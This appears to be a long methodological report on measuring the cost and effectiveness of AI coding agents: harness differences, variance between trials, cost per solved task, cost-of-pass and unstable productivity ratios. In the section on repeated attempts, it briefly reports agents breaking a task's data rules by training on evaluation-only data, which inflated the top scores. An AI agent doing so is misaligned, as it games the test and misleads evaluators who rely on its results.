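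Such trials also distort measured effort, since part of their cost comes from finding an answer online. Smékal (2026) reports in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that, on five SWE-bench tasks, the model Kimi K3 cost only 5% to 19% as much when the prompt stated the fix and asked the model to apply it as when the prompt fully described the problem. An agent that has to search for the fix will save less, but a comparison with web access could still rank agents by how often they look for published fixes.

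An agent without internet access can still find the answer if it is already on the test machine. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the project history supplied with many of their tasks contained later versions of the code, including the fixes. They ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing those versions. None scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

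### Why other studies report larger harness effects

Claw-SWE-Bench also contains some of the largest reported differences between harnesses. It tested seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 tasks. With the model Qwen 3.6-flash, the harness Hermes Agent solved 62.8% of the tasks and GenericAgent solved 38.5%, a gap of 24.3 percentage points.

Liu and Han suggest distrusting such gaps because most studies run each combination only once and some harnesses are poorly connected to the benchmark. The connecting software, called an adapter, gives the task to the agent and collects its changes. With one model and the OpenClaw harness, the solve rate was 19.3% with a basic adapter and 71.2% with a full one. The basic adapter required the model to write its changes in an exact patch format, and 69.1% of the results were unusable. The full adapter let the agent edit the files directly.

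Liu and Han cite an earlier version of the study. The current one averages three runs per combination and uses full adapters throughout, so neither reason explains the 24.3-point gap. The choice of harnesses is a better explanation. Without GenericAgent and another harness derived from it, the gap between the best and worst harnesses falls to 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.4 with GLM 5.1. Liu and Han tested three widely used coding harnesses, so their result is weak evidence of how badly a less suitable one might do.

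With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent solved 250 tasks for $12, or 5 cents per solved task. Hermes Agent solved 286 for $36, or 13 cents each.

Even a full adapter can leave a harness with unsuitable settings. *kw-bench* (2026) describes the changes needed to run a DeepSeek model in Codex, which limits the prompts of models it doesn't recognize to 272,000 tokens and shortens the history through a service that only OpenAI provides. Unsuitable settings could also contribute to large gaps between harnesses running the same model. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers general digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of the tasks in OpenAI's own Codex and 13% in Qwen Code, with one complete run of each. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by reporting the share of trials that ended with a gradable result, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) does.

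In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses, once each, on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed 40-fold, but solve rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points. The 95% interval for the largest difference in solve rate was 0 to 18 points. These results agree with Liu and Han's.

The 40-fold figure is probably an accounting error. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task, solved 48% of the tasks and took 18 turns per trial, or about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone is longer than 750 tokens, so Goose's count almost certainly omits most of the history sent with each call. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because Goose reports totals, but it means little if those totals omit repeated input.

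### Many attempts at one task

A team choosing an agent for its own work may care more about one task than about a benchmark average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. They scored the resulting programs by AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. AUC is the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one.

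They tested six combinations of harness and model, with 52 trials each. The standard deviation among trials of one combination was typically 0.0107, more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst averages. When they compared two combinations using the same model on three trials each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that an evaluator would need roughly 39 to 113 trials of each harness to reliably tell apart harnesses running the same model.

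Looking only at the highest scores would have been even worse. In ten of the 312 trials, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation.

Cost, calculated from published prices, also varied between identical trials. Three trials of one combination cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. For the 25 combinations with complete costs for three trials, the most expensive trial typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

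Some cost differences were too large to be chance. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a trial averaged $0.08 in the harness pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Almost all of pi's input came from the provider's cache, but no more than 11% of Claude Code's did. If Claude Code had had the same share of cached input as pi, its trials would have averaged $0.20. Caching worked normally in Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the same provider. More repetitions would only have given a more precise cost for the faulty combination of model and harness, so evaluators should also check the share of cached input before comparing costs.

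### Keeping the wording of the task the same

The user's wording can also change the cost. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tried 18 versions of the user's instructions on 24 coding tasks. When the instructions were to propose several approaches, compare them and then give the best one, six open-weight models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the plain request. In a typical trial, the models worked out about three approaches and then discarded them.

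Asking the agent to think deeply raised the amount of reasoning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and asking it to be certain raised it by 1.3 to 1.9. Repeating the task description word for word hardly changed the cost, so the longer prompt didn't cause the increase. On one task with an ambiguous description, the agent failed three of five trials when told to keep the work short, because it never opened a file containing the requirements. It failed none of five with the plain request.

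The amount of detail in the task description also affects cost. When Smékal cut a full description down to a short account of what the user wanted, the average cost rose by 29.7%. On one of the five tasks it rose by 115%, with no detectable effect on the solve rate. Agents being compared should therefore receive the same task text, and anyone comparing costs across studies should check how each worded its requests.

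### Why costs can need more repetitions than solve rates

A trial can add at most one solved task, but its cost has no natural upper limit. A few long trials can therefore dominate the average. Here are ten invented trial costs, in dollars:

0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10, 1.30, 1.60, 2.50, 9.50

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | $2.00 |
| Median | $1.05 |
| Mean without the $9.50 trial | $1.17 |
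| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | about $0.90 to $3.80 |

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out that the median describes the cost of a typical trial, but the mean determines the budget. A thousand trials like these would cost about $2,000, while a budget based on the median would be $1,050.

A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain the mean is. A computer draws ten costs at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. In this example the range is wide because about 35% of the samples of ten leave out the $9.50 trial, while others include it two or three times. Even so, the interval may be too narrow. If one trial in a hundred costs $50, ten trials will probably miss it, and the bootstrap can't draw a cost that isn't on the list.

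With costs this uneven, an evaluator would need about 180 trials to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean cost. Estimating a 60% solve rate with the same relative precision would take about 67 trials.

Some tasks have less extreme costs. In Smékal's experiment, which ran 15 trials at each setting, a typical trial cost within a factor of 1.34 of the average. At that spread, about nine trials would be enough for a single task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found more variation, with the most expensive of ten trials typically using about 2.5 times as much input as the cheapest. Bai and colleagues found up to 30-fold differences in rare cases. An evaluator can only find out how much costs will vary by repeating some trials.

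For a whole benchmark, the bootstrap should draw tasks instead of individual trials. Each time it draws a task, it should include all of both agents' trials on that task, which preserves the pairing. Intervals for ratios need extra care when the baseline solves almost no tasks, which a later section covers.

Smékal also found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so the most expensive tasks add the most uncertainty to the total. If the budget allows only a few extra trials, an evaluator should run them on those tasks. Averaging each task's trials before combining tasks keeps the extra trials from giving the expensive tasks more weight.

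## Charging failed attempts to the successful ones

Failed trials cost money too, and researchers account for it in different ways. At least three figures are called "cost per task", and for the same agent the largest can be almost three times the smallest.

### Three figures with one name

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once each.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
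| Solved? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cost | $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $4.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $1.80 | $4.80 |

The agent spends $7.20 on the six tasks it solves and $12.80 on the four it fails, or $20.00 in total.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $20.00 ÷ 10 | $2.00 |
| Mean cost of successful attempts | $7.20 ÷ 6 | $1.20 |
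| Cost per solved task | $20.00 ÷ 6 | $3.33 |

The mean cost of successful attempts excludes the cost of failed ones. If the four failed trials had cost twice as much, the cost per solved task would rise to $5.47, but the mean for successful attempts would still be $1.20.

Counting only successful attempts can also make the more expensive agent look cheaper. Suppose another agent solves the same six tasks for $1.50 each but abandons the other four after spending 50 cents on each. Its successful attempts cost 25% more than the first agent's, but its total spending of $11.00, or $1.83 per solved task, is little more than half the first agent's.

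*SWE Atlas* (2026) averages cost over every trial, so its "cost per task" is a cost per attempt. On two of its task types combined, GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 per attempt and passed about 40% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 and passed about 15%. Dividing cost by pass rate gives roughly $4.75 per solved task for GPT-5.4 and $2.33 for Gemini, so Gemini is more than five times cheaper per attempt but only about twice as cheap per solved task.

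*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) does the opposite and averages cost over completed runs only, on the grounds that a failed run delivers no work to divide the cost by. This is defensible because the paper also reports completion rates and the cost of failures. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run, so reporting only the cost of completed runs would leave out the more expensive ones.

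Some cost labels are ambiguous. *GameEngineBench* (2026) reports a cost "per solved task" of $42.20 for Claude Fable 5 and $7.01 for GPT-5.5. This could mean either the mean cost of successful attempts or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of solved tasks.

### Deriving cost-of-pass

A buyer whose agent fails can try again. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average cost of trying until one attempt succeeds.

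Let R be the probability that one attempt solves the task, and C the average cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The buyer always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails, and the buyer is back at the start with the same expected cost still ahead. If V is the expected cost of getting a correct solution, then:

V = C + (1 − R) × V

Moving the last term to the left gives R × V = C, so:

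cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

By the same reasoning, the buyer needs 1 ÷ R attempts on average for one success. At $2.00 per attempt and a 60% chance of success, that is 1.67 attempts, which cost $3.33.

The $3.33 cost-of-pass matches the cost per solved task in the invented example, but it predicts what one task will cost if the buyer keeps trying, while cost per solved task is based on money already spent on ten different tasks.

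It is also only an average. With a 10% chance of success, a buyer needs ten attempts on average but has a 12% chance of needing more than 20. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this risk.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, and that the buyer can recognize a correct solution. All of these assumptions are questionable for coding agents.

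### Why later attempts succeed less often

*FC-SWE* (2026) reports how many of 500 software tasks a model had solved after each of up to six attempts, averaged over three series of attempts. The table compares the results for its untrained base model with those expected if every attempt at every task had the same 27.9% chance of success. The last column assumes that nobody retries a solved task.

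| Attempts allowed | Solved, actual | Solved, with equal chances | Attempts per newly solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 36.3% | 48.0% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 42.9% | 62.5% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 48.1% | 73.0% | 11.0 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 80.5% | 20.0 |
| 6 | 53.0% | 86.0% | 21.1 |

If every attempt cost $1, each solution from the first round would cost $3.60 and each from the sixth round would cost $21. Dividing the average cost per attempt by the average solve rate would give $3.60 for every round.

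Much of this decline would occur even if attempts at each task were independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. In the first round, it solves half of the 100 tasks. Of the 50 left, 45 are hard, so it solves only nine, or 18%, in the second round. Its chance of solving any given task hasn't changed, but most of the easy tasks have already been solved.

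*The Retry Tax* (2026) studies this problem using Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier. According to its subtitle, retrying the same task can cost more per completion. A single pooled solve rate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of retries.

### Recognizing the correct attempt

Benchmarks use hidden tests to identify the correct attempt at no extra cost, but a developer with a real bug has none, so somebody has to check each attempt. Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking out of their main results but note that it can be added to C.

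Including the cost of checking each attempt can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A costs $2.00 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while agent B costs $0.40 and succeeds 20% of the time. B has the lower cost-of-pass, at $2.00 against $3.33. If checking each attempt costs $5, A's figure becomes $7.00 ÷ 0.6 = $11.67 and B's becomes $5.40 ÷ 0.2 = $27.00. Repairing a bad attempt by hand would add to the cost.

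Imperfect checks also let wrong fixes through, and this is a bigger problem when the agent succeeds less often. Suppose the developer's own tests accept every correct fix but also 5% of wrong ones, and the developer takes the first fix that passes. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, about 3% of accepted fixes will be wrong. If it succeeds 10% of the time, about 31% will be wrong, because the agent produces many more wrong fixes for each correct one.

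In an extreme version of this, Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. A guess among four options costs almost nothing and is right a quarter of the time, but the guesses are useless to anyone who doesn't already know the answers. The $8.07 also includes the cost of human experts for questions the model never got right, which makes the gap look larger.

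### Tasks that no attempt solves

For the 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the result also depends on how the costs are averaged. At $1 per attempt, one attempt at each task costs $100 and solves 50 tasks, so the cost per solved task is $2.00. But cost-of-pass is $1.11 for an easy task and $10 for a hard one, so its average across the 100 tasks is $5.56.

The $2.00 is the average cost per solved task when the agent attempts each task once, and 90% of those solved tasks are easy. Retrying every task until it is solved costs an average of $5.56 per task.

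Suppose the agent can never solve one of the hard tasks. The cost per solved task rises by less than a cent. But that task's cost-of-pass is infinite, because C is divided by zero, so the average cost-of-pass over all 100 tasks is infinite too.

Unsolved tasks are common even with current models. *Robo-SWE* (2026) tested five combinations of model, harness and effort setting, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each combination attempted 236 issues from robot software projects three times. Of these issues, 83 were solved in all 15 runs, 81 in none and 72 in some. Retrying would have helped only with the 72. Some of the 81 may be impossible to solve, however many attempts are made, because their tests are faulty.

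A task can also look impossible because of bad luck. Erol and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per question. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 66% chance of failing all eight. Its estimated cost-of-pass is then infinite, even though the true value is 20 times the cost of an attempt.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) avoids infinite values by averaging cost and success over all tasks before dividing one by the other. Its most accurate agent averaged $0.52 per task and solved 76.67% of 300 tasks, so the paper gives its cost-of-pass as $0.679. This is the same measure as cost per solved task, and it doesn't predict what retrying the unsolved tasks would cost.

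### Capping the cost at an expert's price

Erol and colleagues keep the average over tasks and remove the infinities by assuming that a buyer can always hire a human expert who gets the answer right. For each problem, they take the model's cost-of-pass or the expert's price, whichever is lower, and then average over problems. They estimate the expert's price from the time a problem takes and a typical hourly rate. For example, a GPQA question takes an expert about 35 minutes, which comes to about $58 at $100 an hour.

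The cap makes the average finite, but the expert's price can account for most of it. In the test on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1's attempts cost about 4 cents each and were correct 61% of the time. Its capped average was $3.41 per problem. The published figures imply that R1 never solved five of the 30 problems. Those five, at the expert's price of $20 each, add $3.33 to the average, and the model accounts for the other 8 cents or so.

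When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, the expert's price for an AIME problem fell from $20 to $4.55, and the ranking changed.

| Model | Average with a $20 expert | Average with a $4.55 expert |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | $2.03 | $0.49 |
| o1 | $2.85 | $1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $3.41 | $0.84 |
| o1-mini | $4.80 | $1.19 |

OpenAI's o1 dropped from second place to last of the four, although the models had not changed. It left three problems to the expert, two fewer than R1, but its own attempts added about 85 cents to the average. Solving two more problems justified that expense when an expert charged $20 but not when an expert charged $4.55. The cap therefore penalizes failure, and the size of the penalty depends on the price set for the expert.

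These are old models answering short questions. For coding tasks the price would be harder to set, since an expert may need an hour for one bug and two days for another.

### When a run solves nothing

Cost per solved task is undefined for an agent that solves nothing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project from Princeton, lists two such cases on its page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random set of 50 tasks from the full benchmark. DeepSeek R1 solved none of the tasks at a cost of $4.16, and OpenAI's o3 solved none at a cost of $585.71. The metric can't show that o3's run cost 141 times as much.

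HAL ran models in two harnesses, SWE-Agent and the HAL Generalist Agent, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* shows that o3 failed completely only in the Generalist Agent.

| Model | Harness | Solved, of 50 | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SWE-Agent | 12 | $4.72 | $0.09 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | SWE-Agent | 0 | $4.16 | $0.08 | undefined |
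| DeepSeek R1 | HAL Generalist Agent | 3 | $146.71 | $2.93 | $48.90 |
| o3, medium effort | SWE-Agent | 23 | $483.43 | $9.67 | $21.02 |
| o3, medium effort | HAL Generalist Agent | 0 | $585.71 | $11.71 | undefined |

HAL's costs don't include the discount for cached input, so the actual bills were probably lower in many cases. Cost per success is still undefined when no attempt succeeds, because it requires dividing by zero.

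Cost per attempt distinguishes the two failed runs, but on its own it makes a failed run look better than a successful one that cost slightly more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that HAL's costs per task on this benchmark range from $0.08 to $32.00 and attributes the spread to model prices and harness design. The $0.08 figure comes from the R1 run that solved no tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost one cent more per attempt and solved 12 tasks.

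An evaluator can still give a lower limit for the cost per solved task. An agent that fails all 50 tasks probably has a true solve rate below 5.8%, because an agent with a higher rate would solve at least one of them more than 95% of the time. Dividing each agent's cost per attempt by 5.8% gives lower limits of $1.43 per solved task for R1 and $201 for o3. These limits are rough but more informative than blank cells. The next section covers the further problems of comparing another agent with a baseline that solves nothing.

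### When failures are cheap and when they are expensive

A failed trial costs little if the agent gives up and a lot if it keeps going. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found many cases where the agent gave up. GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code each had to write one agent for every pairing of 51 agent-building software libraries with four benchmarks. Of the 408 results, 232 passed a check that they could run on the benchmark at all.

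Some of the libraries with the lowest cost per attempt also produced the fewest working agents. Attempts with the Langroid library cost an average of $0.69 with GPT-5.4 and $0.24 with Opus, and all eight failed. Huang and colleagues explain that the coding agent found no productive way to use the library and stopped early.

Charging for failures also changes how the other libraries rank on cost. With GPT-5.4, an attempt using Solace cost $1.49 and one in four worked, while an attempt using MCP Agent cost $3.39 and three in four worked. Solace cost less than half as much per attempt but more per working agent, at $5.96 compared with $4.52 for MCP Agent.

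The finished agents behaved similarly when Huang and colleagues ran them on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the PydanticAI library, the agent written by GPT-5.4 used about 6,200 input tokens per task and solved nothing, at a cost of one cent. The agent written by Opus used 920,000 tokens and solved 30% of the tasks, at 15 cents each. Both agents ran on the same small model. Huang and colleagues warn that the generated agents look cheap next to commercial coding agents partly because they give up early on tasks they don't solve.

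Established coding agents tend to keep going on tasks they fail. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The ten tasks the agent failed (17%) accounted for 32% of the spending, so the average failure cost about 2.4 times as much as the average success. Averaging only the successful trials would understate the cost per solved task by 32%, the share of spending that went to failures.

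The cost gap is sometimes smaller. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs lasted about four times as long as successful ones but cost only 27% more.

### Stopping trials that are likely to fail

If failures take a third of the money, stopping them sooner could save some of it, but they are hard to recognize in time. In the 60 tasks that Li and colleagues examined, failed trials on the plotting library Matplotlib averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, so a limit of 30 turns might have worked well. On the documentation tool Sphinx, failures averaged 36 turns and successes 31, so the same limit would have stopped many trials that went on to succeed. Repeated error messages weren't a reliable sign of failure either, because 36 of the 50 successful trials also repeated an error.

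Li and colleagues built a guard that looks for these signs and uses a language model to judge whether the agent is stuck. If it is, the guard prompts the agent to try something else, and stops the trial only if the pattern returns. On 277 tasks in Claude Code, the guard alone cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The solve rate rose by 1.5 points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. Most of the full system's savings of 18.4% to 30.9% came from other changes, such as removing tools the agent never used.

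In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report larger savings from early termination. Their system keeps summaries of tasks that an agent has already solved and gives the agent the most similar one when it starts a new task. After each code change or test, the model rates its confidence that the fix is sufficient, and the trial ends if the rating is high enough. If the agent writes several candidate fixes, a very low rating also stops further attempts.

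On SWE-bench Verified, EET cut the total cost of three agents, each with two models, by 19% to 55%, or 32% on average. The solve rate never fell by more than 0.2 points. Stopping on low confidence loses some solutions, since 9% to 14% of fixes rated below 40 out of 100 were correct. The savings are for the 500 benchmark tasks only and exclude the cost of solving the earlier tasks.

Guo and colleagues also tested early stopping without the summaries of earlier tasks. The table shows the results for Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini.

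| Version | Solved, of 500 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 331 | $161.79 | $0.49 |
| EET | 331 | $116.18 | $0.35 |
| Early stopping without summaries | 279 | $66.50 | $0.24 |

EET is better than the unmodified agent because it solves as many tasks for less money. The version without summaries has the lowest cost per solved task, but it solves 52 fewer tasks than EET. It stops before solving many tasks that EET solves, and those tend to be the expensive ones. EET's 52 extra solutions cost about 96 cents each, so EET is the better choice if a solution is worth more than a dollar to the user.

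## Productivity ratios when the baseline produces little

An agent that solves nothing has no cost per solved task, and it causes a similar problem when it is the baseline in a productivity ratio:

productivity ratio = (system's output ÷ system's cost) ÷ (baseline's output ÷ baseline's cost)

A system's productivity ratio can vary widely with the baseline's output, even when the system does the same work. If a system solves 50 tasks at the same cost as the baseline, it is twice as productive when the baseline solves 25 tasks and 50 times as productive when the baseline solves one. When the baseline solves none, the ratio is undefined.

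### A ratio of 1,880

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of building small web applications, such as calculators and games, from written requirements. The benchmark has 46 projects with 244 requirements and 703 tests, which click and type in the finished application as a user would. The simplest method is a plain prompt that asks the model for all the code. GPT-Engineer has one model build the project in a single pass, and the other four methods divide the work among roles. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last column is calculated from the others.

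| Method | Tests passed | Requirements met | Cost per project | Tests passed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.88% | 45.95% | $0.0160 | 581 |
| GPT-Engineer | 66.59% | 50.83% | $0.0198 | 514 |
| Self-Collaboration | 61.15% | 46.83% | $0.0155 | 603 |
| MapCoder | 63.97% | 47.70% | $0.1091 | 90 |
| ChatDev | 58.93% | 42.71% | $0.1947 | 46 |
| MetaGPT | 0.17% | 0.00% | $0.0951 | 0.27 |

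GPT-Engineer passes about 1,880 times as many tests per dollar as MetaGPT, 11 times as many as ChatDev and 0.88 times as many as the plain prompt.

The ratio of 1,880 comes mostly from the difference in test scores. MetaGPT cost 4.8 times as much per project as GPT-Engineer, while GPT-Engineer's score of 66.59% was 392 times MetaGPT's 0.17%. Since 0.17% of 703 tests is about one test, small changes in MetaGPT's results change the ratio greatly. Its score had a standard deviation of 0.05 points over three runs. If the score were one standard deviation higher, at 0.22%, the ratio would be about 1,450. If it were one lower, at 0.12%, the ratio would be about 2,670. If MetaGPT had passed ten tests, the ratio would be about 225.

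Counting requirements instead of tests makes the ratio undefined, because MetaGPT met none. Changing the model also has a large effect, as these comparisons of GPT-Engineer with MetaGPT show:

| Model | Tests passed, GPT-Engineer | Tests passed, MetaGPT | Ratio, counting tests | Ratio, counting requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.59% | 0.17% | 1,880 | undefined |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.78% | 1.73% | 266 | undefined |
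| Qwen2.5-Max | 63.70% | 2.80% | 157 | 207 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.41% | 10.66% | 37 | 56 |

GPT-Engineer's score stays between 59% and 69%, while the ratio based on tests changes 50-fold. Nearly all of that change comes from MetaGPT.

### Why MetaGPT passed almost nothing

MetaGPT's score could mean that it builds bad software or that it is badly suited to this benchmark. The analysis by Liu and colleagues gives evidence for both.

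Self-Collaboration and MapCoder, which were designed for Python, were adapted to write web code, but MetaGPT was run unmodified. This can't fully explain MetaGPT's poor result, because ChatDev and GPT-Engineer were also run unmodified and both passed more than half of the tests.

Human reviewers then examined 360 of the finished projects across all six methods. Inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors, accounted for 44% of MetaGPT's failures. The coding role often ignored the file structure the architect role had prescribed. Incomplete or inconsistent implementations accounted for another 31%, and missing requirements for 25%. One cause was that the product manager role kept rewriting or shortening the requirements instead of passing them on unchanged.

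Rewriting is especially harmful here because the tests find buttons and other elements by identifiers given in the requirements. An application that uses different identifiers can fail the tests even if it works correctly.

With GPT-4o, MetaGPT passed 45.73% of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, while a plain prompt passed 89.02%. Nearly 30% of MetaGPT's answers didn't use the required function name, a fault that a person could often fix in seconds. On HumanEval-ET, which has more tests for each function, the plain prompt's score fell to 80.49% and MetaGPT's to 0.61%, so the plain prompt's score went from about twice MetaGPT's to 132 times. Stricter tests alone are unlikely to explain MetaGPT's drop, since the other methods lost only about ten points. MetaGPT's output may have been incompatible with the test software.

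MetaGPT did much better on *SWE-Dev* (Du, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which had models add features to existing Python projects, than on E2EDev. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 29.56% of the easier SWE-Dev tasks, compared with 34.47% for a single model call. The single call was 3.4 times as productive per dollar as MetaGPT, whereas on E2EDev with GPT-4o, the plain prompt was about 2,130 times as productive.

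The near-zero score is a reason for caution about running MetaGPT unmodified on detailed web requirements, since many of its programs really were broken. But it isn't a general measure of MetaGPT's ability, and a score 1,880 times higher is no evidence that GPT-Engineer is good.

### How uncertain the ratio is

The standard deviation of 0.05 points covers only reruns on the same 46 projects, so it doesn't show how much results would vary on other projects. If the tests were independent, one pass in 703 would be compatible with a true pass rate from 0.004% to 0.8%, and therefore a ratio from about 400 to 89,000. Tests of the same project tend to fail together, so even this range is probably too narrow.

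Statisticians have a standard method for such cases, which E. C. Fieller published in 1940. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains it for researchers in other fields. Let *y* be the system's average output and *x* the baseline's, with standard errors *s_y* and *s_x*. If the true ratio is *r*, then *y* − *r·x* should be zero apart from chance. Fieller's 95% interval contains every *r* that passes this check. For two independent results and a reasonably large sample, the condition is:

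|*y* − *r·x*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*s_y*² + *r*²·*s_x*²)

As *r* grows, the left side approaches *r·x* and the right side approaches 1.96·*r·s_x*. If *x* is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the right side is larger for all large enough *r*, so the interval has no upper limit.

Suppose a system solves 30 of 50 tasks at the same cost as the baseline.

| Tasks the baseline solves | Ratio | Fieller's 95% interval |
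|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.02 to 2.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.1 to 36 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.7 to 125 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.5 or more, with no upper limit |

In the last row, the formula also allows ratios below about −103, which are impossible because no system can solve a negative number of tasks. If the system and the baseline both solve almost nothing, the method may be unable to rule out any ratio. The limits are approximate because the method assumes that average outputs are normally distributed, which is a rough assumption for so few successes.

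*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) derives the same result from a drawing. The baseline's output goes on the horizontal axis and the system's on the vertical axis, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the interval contains the slope of every line from the origin that meets the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and has an infinite slope.

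Other methods always give finite limits, but statisticians have proved that any such method can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated 5%. This applies to the ordinary bootstrap, though a special version of it avoids the problem. Franz recalculated a published experiment in which the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while all the alternatives gave upper limits below 10.

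According to Franz, the ordinary bootstrap is safe when the baseline's average is more than three times its standard error. When the solve rate is low, the standard error of the number of tasks solved is roughly the square root of that number, so the baseline must solve more than about nine tasks, whatever the size of the benchmark. By the same calculation, Fieller's interval has an upper limit only if the baseline solves at least four tasks.

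Guaranteeing a finite 95% confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution takes more data. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) gives a sufficient condition, which a baseline with solve rate *p* meets if it is run on more than 40 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* tasks. That means more than 360 tasks if the baseline solves 10% of them and more than 3,960 if it solves 1%.

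### Adding a constant to avoid zero

An evaluator can always calculate a productivity ratio, even when the baseline produces nothing, by adding a small constant to each system's output. With GPT-4o, GPT-Engineer met about 124 of E2EDev's requirements and MetaGPT met none. The table shows the ratio after adding the same constant to both counts.

| Requirements added to both | Ratio per dollar |
|---|---|
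| 0.1 | 5,960 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 |
| 5 | 124 |

Doubling the constant roughly halves the ratio. The constant acts as an assumption about how much the baseline would have produced, and the results don't show whether 0.1 or 5 is more realistic. If an evaluator reports only "600 times as productive", readers can't tell that the choice of constant determined that figure.

### Absolute values, differences and a minimum output

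The simplest remedy is to print each system's output and cost beside the ratio. Du and colleagues do this for their scores when they report the effect of extra training on small models. On the harder tasks, the score of the model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 521%, from 1.23% to 7.64%, and that of the model with 7 billion improved by 183%, from 6.68% to 18.89%. The smaller model had the larger relative improvement but gained only 6.4 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the larger one.

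Absolute values also let readers check the baseline. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents try to improve another AI agent. The paper lists two baseline scores on the benchmark LiveMath, 0.147 and 0.261. The improved agents' score of 0.649 is 4.4 times the lower baseline but only 2.5 times the higher one. On SearchQA, where the two baselines are 0.759 and 0.764, the choice of baseline hardly changes the ratio. Reporting absolute values only helps if people who quote the ratio quote them too.

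Unlike ratios, differences stay finite when the baseline produces nothing. With GPT-4o, GPT-Engineer's test pass rate was 66.4 percentage points higher than MetaGPT's and 5.7 points higher than the plain prompt's. The difference from MetaGPT is almost the same as GPT-Engineer's score, so it adds little information. The comparison with the plain prompt is more useful. GPT-Engineer passed about 0.87 more tests per project for an extra 0.38 cents, or 0.44 cents per additional test, while each test the plain prompt passed cost an average of 0.17 cents.

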